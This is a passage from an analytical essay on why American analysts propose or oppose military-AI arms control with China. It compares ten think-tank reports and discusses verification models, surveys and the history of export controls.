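Judgments of what the PLA wants don't fully explain analysts' proposals. If they did, analysts who thought it wanted superiority would mostly reject agreements, and those who thought it was only catching up would mostly support them. Several well-known documents don't fit this pattern. In CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), Jacob Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene write that the PLA wants AI to give it an edge over the United States, yet they recommend negotiating with the PLA as well as holding it back. Stokes argued for talks again, with Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published nine days before Trump arrived in Beijing.

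### Ten documents and their stated reasons

The table lists ten documents with a range of positions. They are not a random sample, so the totals are weak evidence of how common each position is. The last column is a rough judgment of whether each document's argument would fail if its author changed their mind about China's intentions.

| Document | Stated view of Chinese aims | Stated reason for the proposal | Proposal | Does the reason depend on China's intentions? |
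|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Hochberg | Political goals at odds with American ones, including an invasion of Taiwan | China intends to cheat, and limits would be hard to verify | No arms control; cut China off from chips and expertise | Mostly |
| McGuire | To catch up, while treating arms control as a struggle | Beijing will bargain seriously only from far behind | Tighter export controls, then an agreement | Mostly |
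| NSCAI | Chinese promises would probably be empty | No agreed definition and no way to check | No ban on autonomous weapons, but a pledge on nuclear launch | Partly |
| Bresnick and colleagues, *China's AI Arsenal* | Military advantage over the United States | The PLA is buying quickly, and its software could cause miscalculation | Faster Pentagon buying; talks about norms | Partly |
| CSET's study of 58 articles | Chinese experts feel behind | Shortages give Washington leverage, but an arms race would be dangerous | Restrict chips, data and skills; build confidence; negotiate some bans | Partly |
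| Stokes, Sullivan and Greene | An edge over the United States | Military AI could make war or nuclear threats more likely | Constrain China's military AI; negotiate confidence-building measures | Partly |
| Stokes and Remler | Clear ambitions, so far untested | Talks can prevent accidents and strengthen deterrence | Expert talks on nuclear uses; new talks on conventional weapons | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Militaries in general are adopting AI much as they adopted computers | Competition in military AI carries real risks | Confidence-building measures | No |
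| Su and colleagues | None needed | Nuclear-armed states share the same dangers | Rules on behaviour around nuclear forces | No |
| Sisson | None needed | AI could start a crisis and harm civilians | Rules to prevent crises, and preparations for those that happen | No |

China's intentions matter most in arguments for refusing agreements or restricting technology. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, made such an argument to a House panel in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026), he wanted Washington not to loosen export controls, so that it would not "arm the enemy".

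The arguments for talks usually assume much less. Even the four with "no" in the last column assume that Beijing wants to avoid an accidental war, but a PLA seeking dominance could want that too. None of the ten supports talks on the ground that the PLA would be content with parity, which is the argument one would most expect if that reading had shaped the proposals.

### Two ways of distrusting Beijing

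Stokes, Sullivan and Greene identify five ways military AI could raise the risk of war. Only one requires China to gain a military edge, through the combined effect of many separate improvements. The other four concern decision-making and information, uncrewed systems, surveillance, and command and communications, and could raise the risk even between evenly matched militaries.

This probably explains why their nine recommendations look so mixed. Some address a Chinese advantage by constraining China's military AI, though narrowly enough to avoid "self-defeating steps", and keeping American military AI at the cutting edge. Others address the other dangers by negotiating confidence-building measures, continuing to try to set up general crisis channels and making AI a pillar of nuclear diplomacy. Stokes gave Congress similarly mixed advice in 2024, but that testimony isn't independent evidence,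 because he adapted part of it from the 2023 report.

In 2026, Stokes and Remler wanted experts from the American and Chinese governments to work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and officials to discuss cases such as an AI system that launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. They admitted that Beijing had a poor record of keeping commitments, citing a 2015 cybersecurity deal. To people who think talks encourage concessions, they replied that diplomacy can "bolster deterrence rather than invite aggression", because American officials can use it to warn China how the United States would respond to particular actions. They added that China would look like the unreasonable party if it walked out.

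McGuire also doubts Beijing's good faith and thinks Trump and Xi should discuss AI. He seems to disagree with Stokes and Remler mainly about what talks are for. McGuire wants talks to produce limits on powerful AI, so he would first put China further behind. Stokes and Remler want clearer warnings and fewer accidents. These goals don't require either country to give up a military use of AI, and Stokes and Remler think the United States is already in a strong enough position to pursue them.

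*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes three purposes for which governments have negotiated: disarmament, stability and advantage. They have often pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A government that negotiates for advantage doesn't need to think well of its rival. Stokes (2025) made a similar case when he urged Washington to rejoin "the race to set the rules" for military AI. He also suggested that Trump and Xi bring other nuclear powers into the 2024 statement on human control and have their officials work out how to verify it.

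### Whether anyone can check

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that arms control works when it is desirable and feasible. Governments decide whether a limit is desirable by weighing a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes how destabilizing it is. Most countries have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because they are so much more useful.

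A limit is feasible if the rule is clear, governments can make their own forces obey it and can check on each other, and only a few countries have to join. Forces can break a limit by mistake, as German bombers did in August 1940 when they flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both countries' restraint in bombing cities soon collapsed.

China's intentions bear mostly on desirability, since a PLA that relies on a weapon will put a higher value on it. They have much less to do with feasibility, and for AI the hardest part of feasibility is checking. Lamberth and Scharre consider four ways to do it:

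- **Inspecting the software.** A government could change the software as soon as the inspectors left, unless they monitored it continuously or the makers built the permitted code into the hardware.
- **Limiting something visible, such as size or payload.** To prevent swarms of small armed drones, governments would ban all small armed drones, with or without AI.
- **Regulating behaviour.** Rules could cover how an uncrewed ship acts near other vessels, but a rival can't watch what AI does inside a nuclear command system.
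- **Controlling the chips that train large models.** This gets much weaker once a trained model leaks, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

Lamberth and Scharre are most hopeful about chips. They would constrain China's production of advanced chips but keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so that Washington could control their access to computing power later. In this plan, the limits on production prepare the way for arms control. Dodge and Hochberg doubt that inspectors could cap computing power, so they give up on arms control altogether. The two pairs could disagree about chips in this way even if they agreed completely about the PLA.

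Inspections cause a further problem, because one that is thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal military secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a country that might arm secretly and a rival that tries to catch it. Leaving out the discount that they apply to future payoffs, the first country will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, S is what the country loses if the deal ends, G is what it gains from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying.

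With the invented values λ = 0.2, S = 2, G = 8 and k = 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.4, so τ has to be at least 0.625. But suppose that any inspection with more than a 50% chance of detection would expose so much about the country's bases that its rival would be tempted to attack. Then no level of inspection works, and the two countries go without a deal that would have left both better off.

Iraq suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, governments managed to limit battleships, which spies could monitor, but not armies or air forces.

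Coe and Vaynman write that with good enough monitoring, "it does not matter whether either side has revisionist interests", because the other side would catch any cheating and respond. Their model implies that analysts argue about China's intentions largely because nobody can check its software. If so, verification is a rival explanation for the proposals and also determines how much intentions matter.

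This assumes that governments respond to the cheating they detect. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, better inspections would help less than the model implies.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. States almost never reached agreements to limit a technology when its military and civilian versions looked alike and both the armed forces and the economy used it widely. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into this "dead zone" and to stay there even if the rivals were equally strong and both saw benefits in restraint. Their forecast is based on older technologies, but if it is right, the parity reading gives less support to proposals for limiting military AI than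 it seems to. A China that had caught up might agree to limit its missiles, but military AI would still be too hard to check.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they own, although a victim could then respond only after the damage was done. Su and colleagues recommend much the same for AI near nuclear forces. Distrust may also have more effect on the kind of agreement a government wants than on whether it wants one. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that when domestic political change creates uncertainty, governments that expect deception sometimes risk an agreement but insist on intensive verification.

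### The American lead, the dangers of AI and the author's employer

Dodge and Hochberg, McGuire, and Stokes and Remler all think the United States has an advantage. Dodge and Hochberg would protect it by refusing a treaty, McGuire would widen it before seeking limits, and Stokes and Remler think it is already large enough for the United States to enter talks with confidence. An analyst's proposal therefore depends more on what they think Washington can do with its lead than on the belief that it has one.

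Beliefs about danger explain the proposals somewhat better. Under the threshold model, an analyst who fears unrestrained competition should accept an agreement at a lower chance of Chinese compliance. Horowitz and Scharre call worries about an AI arms race "overblown", whereas MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, describes both countries as fighting for supremacy. Despite this difference, all three think the competition could go badly wrong and favour talking. McGuire is again the exception, because he takes the danger of AI-enabled terrorism seriously but still wants pressure first.

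The author's institution also seems to matter, though it is hard to say how much. The National Institute for Public Policy published Dodge and Hochberg's work and the paper on Washington's reluctance to punish cheating, which also ridicules the idea that hostile states would limit the weapons they consider critical. Three of the ten documents in the table come from CNAS, and all three support talks. But CNAS also published Work and Grant's warning about a Chinese offset, which did not propose a treaty.

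In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire called controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them one of the most powerful tools the United States has. His career would have been a poor guide to this view, since one might expect a former arms-control official to put negotiation first. Think tanks also choose whom to hire and publish, so colleagues may agree because they held the same views before they joined.

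### What the surveys measure

Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, come closest to measuring how Americans judge China's intentions, but they did not ask about AI. In December 2022 they asked 1,270 American foreign-policy experts and 1,931 members of the public to rate, from 0 to 6, how much China's Belt and Road Initiative, which builds ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, threatened US interests.

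Policymakers from the George W. Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations rated the threat 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than think-tank researchers, academics and the public did. Among these policymakers, Republicans rated it 1.05 points higher than Democrats did. Security specialists rated it higher than other experts did, by about half a point among think-tank researchers, while East Asia specialists rated it 0.3 to 0.4 points lower.

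Threat ratings mix intentions with capabilities, and judgments about a port may not apply to drone swarms. Differences in ratings between professions and parties are still relevant, because profession and party could affect both how people interpret the PLA's intentions and which proposals they favor. A former official and a professor might therefore disagree about the PLA and about arms control without either opinion causing the other.

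Lin and Ralston also randomly assigned people different versions of a statement by China's foreign minister. A version in which China forgave or restructured African debts lowered think-tank researchers' ratings by half a point, which fits Kydd's theory of costly signals. A version that accused China's critics of double standards raised policymakers' and the public's ratings by about 0.23 points. None of the versions seemed to reassure the policymakers.

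In April and May 2025, Gallup polled 3,128 American adults, of whom 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that if respondents thought another country was developing them, support rose to 53% and strong support rose from 12% to 25%. The headline names China, but the result is about any foreign country. It also reflects a reaction to what a rival can build, whatever the rival intends, so someone could give the same answer whether they thought China was frightened or expansionist.

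Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Beyond Killer Robots*. In January 2026, they surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. On a seven-point scale, support for these uses was 0.45 points higher for each extra point of belief in AI's benefits and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of hawkishness.

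They also asked how far people trusted China to behave responsibly in the world, which is fairly close to a question about intent. In an exploratory analysis, trust in China had no clear association with support for military AI in any of the nine countries. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, perhaps because the war in Ukraine made the threat feel close. But China is at least as close to Taiwan, and distrust of China had no clear association with support there.

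Survey respondents who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that some people may think a powerful technology is too dangerous to leave to rivals, though their survey can't test this. If that explanation is right, fear of AI could lead people to support an arms race as easily as arms control. The respondents were members of the public, however, and people who write about the PLA professionally may reason differently.

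### Which comes first, the reading or the proposal?

The history of American export controls offers another way to look for the effect of intent. In the 1980s the United States sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar because both countries opposed the Soviet Union. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis by Kot (2025), describes how Washington tried from the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse, to let Chinese civilian companies buy technology with both civilian and military uses while keeping it from the PLA. Kot argues that this became harder under Xi, who drew private companies into defence work through the policy of military-civil fusion.

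American officials responded by blacklisting more companies. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts sales of American technology to the organizations on it. In May 2019, it included 132 Chinese entities accused of helping the PLA, and by March 2025 it included 712. These additions made up 66% of all new Chinese entries in that period. In October 2022, Washington also restricted sales of advanced chips to all buyers in China.

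The change since the 1980s suggests that a large shift in how Washington views China can transform policy. The later tightening is harder to attribute to a new reading of the PLA's aims. According to Kot, officials lost confidence that they could tell military buyers from civilian ones. That could have happened whether they thought the PLA wanted dominance or parity.

Kot acknowledges that hostility towards China could instead lead officials both to tighten controls and to see every Chinese company as part of the military. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare two periods with equal hostility, where civilian and military buyers were easier to tell apart in one than in the other. Kot doubts that such periods exist.

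People who favour arms-control talks may read China's intentions more kindly because they want the talks to succeed, and people who favour export controls may find it convenient to believe that China always cheats. But these preferences can't fully determine how people read China's intentions, since Stokes, MacCarthy and Qi all describe a China that seeks advantage and still recommend dialogue.

But authors also write for particular readers, so the views in the table may differ from what they believe. Stokes and Remler were trying to persuade President Trump, and they promised that talks would "signal strength toward China". Saying that the PLA was merely frightened would hardly have helped their case, even if they had privately thought so. An analyst who sounds hawkish may partly be trying to get readers to consider talks.

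An experiment like Lin and Ralston's could do better. Researchers could give half of a group of analysts evidence that the PLA seeks dominance and the other half evidence that it seeks parity, then ask them all which agreements they would accept. To test for the reverse effect, they could tell half of a second group that inspectors had found a reliable way to verify limits on military AI, then ask the whole group what the PLA wants. If the analysts who were told this judged China's intentions more favorably than the rest, the prospect of an agreement would be influencing their judgment of intent.
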